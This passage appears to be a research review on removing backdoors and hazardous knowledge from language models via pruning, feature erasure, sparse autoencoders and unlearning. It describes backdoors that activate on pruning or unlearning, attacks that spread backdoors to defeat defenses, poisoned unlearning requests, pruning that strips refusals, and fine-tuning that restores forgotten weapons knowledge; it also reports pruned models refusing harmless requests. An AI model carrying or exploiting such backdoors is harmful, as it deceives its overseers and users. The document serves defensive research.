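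Before pruning, the attacked version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of five models attacked, gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests, so it looked safer than the original model, which did so for 7.3%. After pruning removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer, the attacked version gave harmful answers to 92.3% of dangerous requests, compared with 9% for the original model pruned in the same way. In other tests of the attack, pruned models refused up to 98.7% of harmless requests or included the word "McDonald's" in up to 99.5% of their answers.

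The attack was not always this effective. With one pruning method and a fixed pattern of deletions, the attacked Llama model gave harmful answers to 19.3% of dangerous requests, barely more than the original model's 18.7%.

The people in this scenario prune to make the model smaller, but a defender who pruned by the same scores hoping to remove a backdoor would also activate the harmful behavior. This danger differs from entanglement, in which removing the harmful behavior also removes something useful. Here the deleted weights matter mainly because they suppress the harmful behavior, which may be quite separate from the useful abilities.

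Fine-tuning also shows that a model's harmful behavior and useful abilities can change independently. Egashira and colleagues took an attacked and pruned version of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it on general instructions. Its abilities improved, but it kept giving harmful answers. When they added examples of refusals to the training data, harmful answers fell to nearly zero within five training steps, and abilities improved about as much as before. A defender who knows what the harmful behavior is can therefore remove it with little training and almost no loss of ability. But a defender who doesn't know may fine-tune on general data, see the abilities improve, and miss that the harmful behavior remains.

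Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, credit Tian and colleagues with showing in 2021 that pruning can activate backdoors in image classifiers. Evans and Tanner produced a similar effect in Phi-2, a small language model, with a backdoor that needs both pruning and a trigger in the question. Pruning 20% of the weights raised attack success from 32% to 99.3%. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 90% to 64.5%, which a defender monitoring accuracy would have noticed. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, accuracy fell only from 91% to 88.5%.

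Evans and Tanner also work out how much pruning is certain to be safe for a given input. Let γ be the margin, meaning the network's score for the right answer minus its highest score for any other. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the overall size of the change to the weights, and L a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights do. Pruning can change the answer only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

For one tested image, the margin was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, which is below the margin, so the answer could not change. At 11% the guarantee no longer held, but the answer did not change until 17%. The guarantee covers a single input and depends on an accurate estimate of L.

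The inequality also limits what pruning can repair. Suppose a triggered input already produces the attacker's answer, and let γ now be that answer's lead over the others. Pruning that is too light to satisfy the inequality cannot change the answer. A defender who prunes lightly enough to be sure of not activating a hidden backdoor may therefore be unable to remove one that is already active.

Unlearning, another removal method, can also activate hidden behavior. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes image classifiers whose backdoor becomes active when the owner has the model unlearn certain training examples. Fine-pruning then weakened the backdoor only after deleting many neurons, with a substantial loss of accuracy.

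### Choosing what to delete by other evidence

Shared neurons defeat pruning that selects neurons by their activity, but they do not make removal impossible, because a defender can also find a backdoor by other signs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several pruning rules that use such signs. One makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the weights and looks for the neurons that bring out the backdoor. Another makes the network forget its normal task, lets it relearn the task from clean data, and uses the change to identify neurons the task does not need. A third requires no data. It calculates from the weights how strongly each group of neurons could react to a small change in its input, and deletes the most sensitive groups.

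Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses, including these rules. Some of the attacks make triggered inputs produce activations similar to those of clean inputs, as Tan and Shokri's attack did. Defenses that examine the weights still defeated these attacks easily, because a few neurons remained much more important to the backdoor than the rest, so the defenses could separate the backdoor from the main task.

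The researchers then built an attack that repeatedly weakens those prominent neurons during training, so that the backdoor spreads through the whole network. It survived four pruning defenses and five fine-tuning defenses better than any of the 12 other attacks. The backdoor resists removal because defenders have no small group of neurons to find, rather than because it shares neurons with a useful task. Some other change to the weights might still remove it easily.

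For language models, the best rule for pruning seems to depend on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to delete without knowing the trigger. Choosing by gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but one strategy using reinforcement learning and another using uncertainty estimates worked better when it was a writing style. A defender who does not know what kind of trigger to expect has no obvious reason to prefer one of these strategies.

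Pruning dormant neurons may still be worth trying, because it takes little compute and some attacks still use them. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) puts a backdoor for AI agents into neurons that are dormant on ordinary tasks. The paper notes that this makes them candidates for pruning, but does not establish whether any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

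## Overlapping feature directions and the cost of erasing one

A defender can erase a direction in the activation space instead of deleting neurons. This avoids the problem of shared neurons if the harmful and useful directions are perpendicular, but it works less well when they overlap.

### What erasing a direction removes

The usual way to erase a feature is projection. Let v be an arrow of length 1 that represents a harmful feature, such as the presence of a trigger. For every input, the defender measures how far the activations extend along v and subtracts that much of v from them. Let u be an arrow of length 1 for a useful feature, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between u and v. ρ is 0 when the arrows are perpendicular, 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

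The useful arrow has one part along v and one part along a perpendicular arrow s, also of length 1:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

Projection deletes the first part, so the squared length of what remains of u is 1 − ρ².

The defender could instead look for an edit that erases v and leaves u whole. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out what this requires if the edit P is linear, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a fixed table of numbers. Applying P to both sides of the equation, with Pu = u and Pv = 0, gives

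Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

The arrow s had length 1 and now has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), so any linear edit that achieves this must amplify some input by at least that factor. One such edit amplifies no input by more than that. When ρ is 1 or −1, the two arrows lie on the same line, and every linear edit that erases one also erases the other.

Some defenders may prefer to protect the useful feature and accept an incomplete erasure. The method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) takes the directions to be erased, subtracts whatever they share with the directions to be kept, and projects out only the rest. This leaves u unchanged, but the part of v that lies along u also survives, with squared length ρ². The table compares the three options by the squared length that remains of each feature.

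| ρ | Angle | Useful feature left after projecting out v | Least amplification that erases v and keeps u whole | Harmful feature left after erasing only its unshared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53° | 64% | 1.25 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 7.1 | 98% |

Amplification is harmful because activations also contain other features and random variation. At ρ = 0.99, a stray disturbance of size 0.1 along s becomes one of size 0.71 along u, so later layers may process it as the useful feature. Plain projection leaves the disturbance at 0.1 but shrinks the useful feature from 1 to 0.14. Both methods give the same signal-to-noise ratio.

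Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that any two projections that erase the same directions lead to the same predictions if a final linear layer is retrained after the erasure with no penalty on large weights. The choice of projection matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do with a large language model.

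A defender can also limit the amplification and accept some damage to u. At ρ = 0.99, an edit that erases v completely and amplifies no vector more than twofold must move u by at least 0.72 times u's length.

### Erasing a concept from a real language model

In practice, a defender often wants to remove the information about a concept rather than one known direction. *LEACE* (2023) gives a small example of how to do this with little disruption. Each data point has two numbers. The first is randomly 1 or −1, and the second is the first plus a hidden label that is also 1 or −1. Setting the second number to zero removes the label and changes the data by an average squared distance of 2. Replacing the second number with the first removes the label just as completely but changes the data by only 1.

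Small changes to the data can still damage a particular task, so Holstege and colleagues also require the edit to preserve the statistical link between the activations and a chosen useful label. They tried to remove stereotypes about occupations from Llama models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, each one-point rise in a word's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19. Both edits almost eliminated the effect of the stereotype, but *LEACE* reduced this factor to 7.7, while their edit reduced it only to 13.4.

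On two Llama 2 models, the new method raised the factual effect well above its original level, so it too distorts the model. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers. They also tested text classifiers on datasets where the unwanted concept was correlated with the useful task to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more their method outperformed ordinary methods, which removed much of the useful signal along with the concept.

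### A toy model with two opposed features

Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case, ρ = −1, in a network small enough to trace every contribution. It receives 16 numbers, each of which is zero 90% of the time and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses them into four numbers, and the network then tries to reconstruct all 16. The researchers fixed the encoder so that two of the features pointed in opposite directions, then treated one as useful and the other as unwanted.

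Erasing the shared direction raised the average squared error on the useful feature from 0.020 to 0.046 across 30 networks. The LEACE edit raised it by about the same amount. When the researchers instead left the compressed numbers unchanged and trained only the output weights to remove the unwanted feature from the output, the error on the useful feature stayed at 0.020.

This worked because each output passes through a ReLU, a nonlinear function that discards negative values. One output can therefore respond to one end of the shared line and another output to the other end. The impossibility result covers only linear edits, and researchers have built nonlinear erasers. *MANCE* (2026) describes one that repeatedly trains a nonlinear detector for the concept and moves the activations toward the detector's decision boundary, where its output no longer indicates whether the concept is present.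 The paper's own method restricts such edits to activations that the network could naturally produce, which made them more precise in a wide range of tests.

The unwanted feature was still in the network but had stopped showing in the output. Samanta and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input containing the feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a larger set of 100 networks, the unwanted feature's output had an AUROC of 0.505 after suppression. This rose to 0.815 when the researchers reset a single number, the bias (the fixed offset added before the ReLU), to its value before suppression. Training had pushed the bias so low that the ReLU turned almost every response into zero, but the weighted sum still carried the signal.

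The recovery was partial and required a saved copy of the old bias. With the decision threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained the feature. A cruder repair, taking the absolute value of the suppressed score, made the output larger but gave an AUROC of 0.159, because the output responded more strongly to the useful feature than to the unwanted one.

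The result changed when the encoder could train too. The length of the unwanted feature's contribution to the compressed numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and resetting the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501. A more flexible classifier trained on the compressed numbers still reached 0.72, although a little added noise reduced that to chance. The average error on the other 15 features fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152, mostly because the encoder could train, since the error also fell to 0.0165 without any suppression. A defender limited to linear edits doubled the error on the useful feature, while one who could retrain the whole network made the unwanted feature much harder to detect and lost no accuracy on average.

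In a further experiment, the researchers started from the suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs. This almost eliminated the unwanted feature's contribution, because it had been interfering with those outputs. But when they repeated the training with the unwanted feature absent from every input, the contribution did not shrink at all. A defender who fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data is in a similar position if the trigger never appears in that data. The trigger may interfere with useful features, but the interference doesn't occur during clean training, so the training doesn't reduce it.

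### Can an attacker choose what overlaps?

An attacker who wants erasing a harmful feature to damage a useful capability needs ρ close to 1 or −1. Training data has some influence on ρ. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small networks with free encoders and varied how often two features could appear in the same input. The features ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. This makes sense because features that are never active at the same time can share a line without being confused. But the procedure that kept the features from occurring together also made each one rarer, which may account for part of the increase.

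Features that often occur together may be arranged differently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts. The networks arranged features according to which ones were active together, so that the overlap between active features helped reconstruct the lists instead of adding noise. An attacker who controls the training data might therefore pull a trigger toward a useful feature by always pairing them, or push it to the opposite side by never pairing them. Neither method would be reliable, since even in the most favorable setting of Samanta and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of the networks placed the two features opposite each other.

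Strong overlap also causes problems for the attacker. The network has to distinguish the trigger from the useful feature, or the backdoor will activate on ordinary inputs. At ρ = 0.99, only the small perpendicular part separates them, and noise there will disrupt the backdoor as well as the defender's edit. The network can avoid this by using a nonlinear cue, such as which end of a line is active or, as in the pruning-aware attack, how strongly a neuron responds. But a defender who discovers the cue can use it too.

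Another approach is to look for overlaps that already exist. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that some features with unrelated meanings interfere strongly inside language models, and that the same interference appears in models with different designs and training. They used it to manipulate what models wrote, but not to protect a backdoor from removal. If overlaps carry over between models, an attacker could study them in one model and exploit them in another.

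The most direct evidence that someone can exploit an existing overlap comes from unlearning requests. A company may agree to remove particular people, brands or other entities from its model. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a legitimate-looking request can damage the model's knowledge of an entity not named in the request, because the model's representations of the named and unnamed entities overlap. The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models and used another model to score the answers from 0 to 1. Scores for the unnamed targets fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.082 for unrelated entities. When the researchers requested the removal of the same number of randomly chosen entities, the targets' scores fell by only 0.052.

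The names in the request shared almost no spelling with the targets and were only moderately similar in meaning, so a person reviewing the request would be unlikely to notice the connection. Removing the requested entities less aggressively would not solve the problem either, because a Llama model's knowledge of the requested entities and of the targets fell together as the researchers trained it for longer.

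It is less clear how much the representations overlap. The similarity of linked pairs was almost perfect when measured on the names alone, but it averaged 0.26 when the names appeared inside questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The random requests are also an imperfect comparison, because Li and colleagues matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them.

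They then tried to repair the damage by retraining the model to recover the targets while pushing the overlapping representations apart. On Llama, the targets' average score rose from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84, but the score for the entities the model was supposed to forget also rose, from 0.40 to 0.56. In a closer analysis of some linked pairs, the similarity of the names fell from almost 1 to below 0.1. A defender can therefore reduce overlap by training, though here the training also restored part of what the model had been made to forget.

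### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

If overlap is the problem, a defender might first separate the features and then switch off only the harmful one. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For activations x, it finds strengths zⱼ for the dictionary directions dⱼ, so that

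x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Most of the strengths are zero for any given input. In a common version, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, which discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one feature, even when there are far more features than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, says that research on toy models of superposition prompted this kind of work.

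Because a sparse autoencoder calculates feature strengths nonlinearly, it can in principle separate features that no projection could. Whether it does depends on how often the features are active together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that full recovery is possible when features are so rare that hardly any two occur at once, but not in general. In one of their examples, two opposed features have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel out, leaving 0.2 on the shared line, so the original strengths are lost before the autoencoder is applied. It then assigns 0.2 to the first feature and zero to the second.

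Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations that contained 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction did not show that an autoencoder had found the right features.

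Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. This is a serious limitation for backdoor removal, because an attacker normally picks a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary text. A defender who knows the trigger could add examples of it to the autoencoder's training data, but could also train a detector for it directly.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they set important parts at random, then froze them or let them change only slightly. On real activations, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has separated a model's actual features.

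Features that point in opposite directions cause a more specific failure. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. The better autoencoder had a dictionary entry closely aligned with every feature, but two of these entries never became active when their feature was present. Both features belonged to opposed pairs. The autoencoder had learned only one entry for each pair, and because an entry's activation cannot be negative, it responded to only one of the two features.

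A defender who switched off that entry to remove the silent feature would remove its useful partner instead. According to Bal, more training would not help, because the autoencoder has described the shared line accurately. The entry is still somewhat useful, since forcing it to a negative value brings out the silent feature. Bal also checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model. Only seven of 83 concepts had a reasonably well-aligned entry, and one of those seven entries never responded to its concept. This sample is too small to estimate how common the failure is.

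### From toy models to large ones

The limits on linear edits hold in any number of dimensions, but the expected overlap between directions shrinks as that number grows. If two directions are random, erasing one removes on average 1/d of the other's squared length, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 25% in four dimensions, but only about 0.02% in 4,096. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large model could therefore store an enormous number of features, and erasing any one of them would remove little of the others.

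*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that language models do not keep all their features nearly perpendicular. It finds that features with related meanings align, at least among a small set that people had rated. It notes that attempts to strengthen or weaken one feature often have unintended effects on others, and suggests that forcing related features to be perpendicular might distort the concepts themselves.

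If this is right, erasing a harmful direction should do little damage to most abilities and more to closely related ones. Kim and colleagues' experiment fits that pattern, since erasing a backdoor's direction weakened the model's refusals but hardly affected its capability scores. Li and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it, because the damage fell on entities with little obvious relation to the ones in the request.

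The amount of superposition also seems to vary between networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. In toy models, the estimate had a 0.94 correlation with the true amount of superposition. In networks they trained on algorithmic tasks, they found no more features than neurons. The estimate can't be checked this way in large language models, where the true amount is unknown, and it depends on autoencoders that may miss rare features.

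The result about hidden features is less robust than the geometric one. When Samanta and colleagues added a second layer to their network, resetting the bias raised AUROC only to 0.538. When they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, suppression made the output small but left AUROC at 0.85, so there was nothing for the reset to recover. In networks that had learned their own encoders, the reset raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.66. They also changed a bias in a very small language model, and the probability of the suppressed token rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so this does not show that the model had recovered the ability to identify when the token was appropriate.

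## Harmful and useful knowledge in unlearning experiments

In the toy networks, researchers often chose which features would overlap. A developer removing dangerous knowledge from an ordinary language model has to deal with whatever overlap training produced. Because nobody entangled that knowledge with useful abilities on purpose, unlearning experiments give some idea of how entangled the two are by default.

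### What an unlearning run trades away

A language model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A simple unlearning run adjusts the weights to minimize

loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

The positive number λ sets how much forgetting counts. At each step, the training program takes some text from both sets and calculates the gradient of the whole expression. Where both kinds of text depend on the same weights, the two terms can push those weights in opposite directions. A larger λ makes the model forget more but usually weakens its other abilities more. The loss on the forget set can also rise without limit, so training for too long ruins the model.

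In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. For each set, they ran three unlearning methods on two language models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B under gradient ascent, which here raised the loss on the forget set without protecting the model's other knowledge. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a higher value is worse.

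| Text tested | Perplexity compared with before | Fall in accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.0 times as high | 9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.5 times as high | 3.6 points |
| Passages on other topics | 2.3 times as high | 2.9 points |

Average perplexity followed this order for both models and all three methods, although the other two methods raised perplexity on the forget set much less, by 5% to 65%. In the table, accuracy fell almost as much on other topics as on the same topic. Most of the collateral damage in that test therefore had little to do with the subject the model was supposed to forget.

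Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning, mostly from properties of the texts. The best single clue was the distance in average meaning between the forget set and the text at risk, as measured by a separate language model. For Llama with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation in damage for topics it had not been trained on. It is less clear how well such a predictor ranks the risks, because for another method on Llama the paper gives a rank correlation of 0.59 in one place and at least 0.86 in another.

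### Training models to keep biology separate

Shared internal structure would make damage fade with distance from the unlearned material, but related texts also share content, which could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can keep the texts and the unlearning method the same and change only the model. Wybitul and colleagues did this with six 254-million-weight language models, all trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text.

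They controlled the separation with selective gradient masking. It is a variant of gradient routing, in which the trainer decides which weights each example may change. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. The training program then treated each article in one of three ways:

- **Biology articles.** The whole network reads the article and the program calculates the gradients as usual. It then sets the gradients of all weights outside the biology part to zero, so only the biology part learns from the article.
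- **A random tenth of the other articles.** The program switches off the biology part before the network reads the article. The rest of the network has to predict the text without it, and only the rest learns.
- **All remaining articles.** The whole network reads and learns normally.

Switching off the biology part keeps the network from relying on it for general work. Developers would normally delete that part after training, removing the biology knowledge with it. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

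The six models were trained with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps. If the researchers had scattered the masked steps throughout training, even a small share would have separated biology strongly, because a part of the network that already specializes in biology also absorbs biology from unlabeled articles.

To check the result, the researchers compared the last layer's activations on biology articles with those on other articles. By all three measures they used, more masking pushed the two further apart. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models form two groups. Activations on medicine, chemistry and earth science articles also moved away from those on the remaining subjects, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect this is because those articles contain some unlabeled biology.

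They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent uses the objective given above, with extra weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains only on the non-biology articles and adds a reward for moving the weights away from their starting values, so knowledge that training on those articles does not preserve tends to decay. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations in a middle layer toward a random direction on biology text and holds them in place on all other text.

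The comparison is at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the model gave the correct tokens about two-thirds of their former probability (geometric mean).

| Unlearning method | Damage to distant subjects in the ordinary model, relative to the most separated models | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as large | About 4 times as large |
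| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as large | Larger, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times as large | No clear difference |

The 1.3-fold difference is also within the margin of error, so the evidence comes from the other two methods. One RMU result does not fit the pattern well, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models although its biology knowledge was hardly more separate than the ordinary model's. RMU also damaged all the models very little, roughly a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers.

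Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking alters the training procedure and may change other properties of the model. An obvious example is where the knowledge is stored. Masking gathers biology knowledge into a few weights, and this compactness might itself make the knowledge easier to remove. The texts and the unlearning method were the same for every model, so they cannot explain the difference.

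### Why forgotten facts come back

Entanglement may also explain why unlearning often fails to last. Earlier researchers restored supposedly forgotten facts by fine-tuning a model on different facts from the same field. The new facts did not contain the old ones, so the model must have kept them in some form.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that the usual unlearning methods damage general representations, which harmful and harmless knowledge share. The model then fails on the harmful questions because they depend on these representations. Fine-tuning on other facts repairs the representations, and the model can use the harmful knowledge again.

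Sondej and Yang's simplest example is the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by removing this fact, but also by damaging the model's understanding of the word "capital". They compared the weight changes for different sentences in a small Llama model and found that unlearning this sentence disrupts a similarly worded fact more than it disrupts the same fact in German or Portuguese. By their measure, it disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the original sentence, the German translation 54% as strongly, and the Portuguese translation 4% as strongly.

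They also ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack. Forgetting that occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but later forgetting was usually reversible. A developer who accepts a few percent of collateral damage to get more forgetting may therefore find that the extra forgetting does not last.

Their method, CIR, tries to keep the general representations out of the edit. When a network learns from a token, the change to a block of weights is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the block and the gradients arriving at its output. CIR filters both lists before multiplying them:

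1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and gradients.
2. Calculate the average of each, and the directions along which they vary most. Sondej and Yang used 24 such directions for the activations and 36 for the gradients.
3. Subtract from each list whatever lies along the average and those directions.
4. Multiply what remains to get the change in the weights.

The subtraction is the same projection used to erase a feature direction, but CIR applies it to the edit instead of the running model. The model keeps the common directions, and the edit largely avoids them.

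Sondej and Yang tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Random guessing gets 25% of the answers right. They stopped CIR once the loss on general text had risen by 0.1%. No older method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under that limit, so they raised the limit to 3% for those methods. They then fine-tuned each model on other facts from the same field for 100 passes.

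After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the older method had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before reaching the level of guessing, so a ratio of 80 implies that the older method's lasting reduction on biology was less than one point. The tuning experiments give a more useful comparison. With a damage limit of 0.5%, accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers, an older method, 43.7% when CIR filtered that method's edits, and 37.4% when Sondej and Yang also replaced its objective with their own.

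CIR relies on the assumption that whatever is common in the forget set is irrelevant. This is reasonable for facts, because the representation of a particular virus, for example, is rare. Sondej and Yang warn that the assumption may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations could be common in all kinds of text.

### Removing one subject from part of the network

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, also try to avoid shared structure, but they first look for the parts of the network that matter most to the harmful knowledge. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. It copies one component's activations from one question to the other, measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes, and keeps the components with the largest effects.

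Within those components, LOCUS finds the directions along which the paired questions differ. It excludes any part of those directions that ordinary tasks also use and projects the rest out of the weights. It then trains the model briefly to forget what remains. This training can change only about 1% of the weights in the chosen components, and before each step LOCUS removes the directions from the update that would most affect ordinary tasks.

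On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 67.4% to 64.9%. Gradient ascent caused about as much forgetting but lowered MMLU accuracy to 56.8%. According to the paper, LOCUS kept 95.8% of the model's overall utility and gradient ascent kept 87.4%. However, averaging the paper's benchmark scores gives only about 79% for gradient ascent, so the real gap may be wider.

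The edits were also specific to one subject. Removing biology lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, while accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% on cybersecurity and from 59.9% to 59.3% on chemistry. The two smaller models in the study gave similar results.

Das and Roy measured the overlap between the directions for harmful knowledge and those for ordinary tasks. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the ordinary directions fully contain the harmful ones), the overlap was between 0.19 and 0.32. The harmful knowledge was also only loosely concentrated, with the most important fifth of the components accounting for about half of the measured effect (47% to 58%, depending on the model). Dangerous knowledge in these models was partly entangled with ordinary abilities, but loosely enough that a careful edit could remove most of it, as measured by test scores, with little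 loss of those abilities.

Das and Roy restored much of the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the edited Qwen model on 100 biology questions that were not in the test. After 100 steps, its accuracy had risen to 58.4%, about three quarters of the way back to the original score. The model that had gone through gradient ascent recovered almost completely, and much faster. This fits Sondej and Yang's account. LOCUS raised the model's perplexity on general text from 8.42 to 8.91, a rise in loss of about 2.7%, far above the 0.1% at which they found that forgetting stops being durable.

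### A separate mechanism for harmful answers

Knowing something dangerous and writing a dangerous answer are different abilities, and the second appears to be easier to separate. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs in order to comply with harmful requests. They first disabled the model's refusals and collected its harmful answers. For each weight W they then calculated

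score = W × (gradient of the loss on the harmful answers with respect to W)

A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that were also important for harmless instructions, and set the rest to zero. The zeroed weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 out of eight billion.

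Pruning selected weights disrupted harmful answers even when the model could not refuse. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and also wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for it. Pruning then cut its harmfulness score by 82% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 points. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10 points, the harmfulness score dropped by 97%. The pruned models often produced repetitive nonsense instead of instructions. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

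The mechanism also seems to be shared across types of harm. Weights that the researchers identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical violence. A defender who knows about one kind of harmful answer could therefore weaken others without having examples of them.

Pruning worked less well on Llama against one attack, which puts invented exchanges before the real request. In these exchanges, the model appears to comply with harmful requests. With 256 of them, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score by only 44%, compared with more than 90% for two Qwen models. With 16, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the original.

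Pruning also made the Llama model refuse 70% of ordinary requests for financial advice, up from 2%, a side effect that standard tests would miss. The Qwen models still answered most of these requests, though often after an apology. Models learn to refuse some financial questions, such as how to trade on inside information, and the researchers think the pruned weights are tied to whole topics in which refusals are common.

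The separation seems to come largely from safety training. Orgad and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through successive stages of its training and disabled its refusals at each of the later stages. After the model had trained on example answers, pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 points could remove only 38.5% of its harmfulness. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones, pruning could remove 94.1%. For Mistral 7B, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, the figure was 39.7%. The researchers note that they cannot fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. Size also matters, since they could not separate harmful answers from useful abilities in the smallest Qwen model they tested, which has 1.5 billion weights.

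### Knowledge, behavior and willingness

Orgad and colleagues ran the same procedure on factual knowledge, using the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions. This time, as trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models.

That result is compatible with the success of LOCUS because the targets were different. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the recall of facts in general, while Das and Roy removed one subject and left the others. A model can apparently lose particular facts with little effect on its other abilities, but nearly every task needs the mechanism for retrieving facts.

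Writing harmful answers takes more than knowledge. After pruning, the models could still explain why a request was dangerous once the researchers supplied the first words of the explanation to get past a refusal. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability to write harmful answers, so most of the knowledge behind them must have survived. But the separation was imperfect, since the pruned Llama model labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful when asked to classify them, up from 2%.

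Orgad and colleagues also made models more willing to answer harmful requests by pruning weights that barely overlapped with the ones for writing harmful answers. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, and that of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 100% to 4%. But the pruning also made the models worse at recognizing harm. The Qwen model recognized only 63% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 99%.

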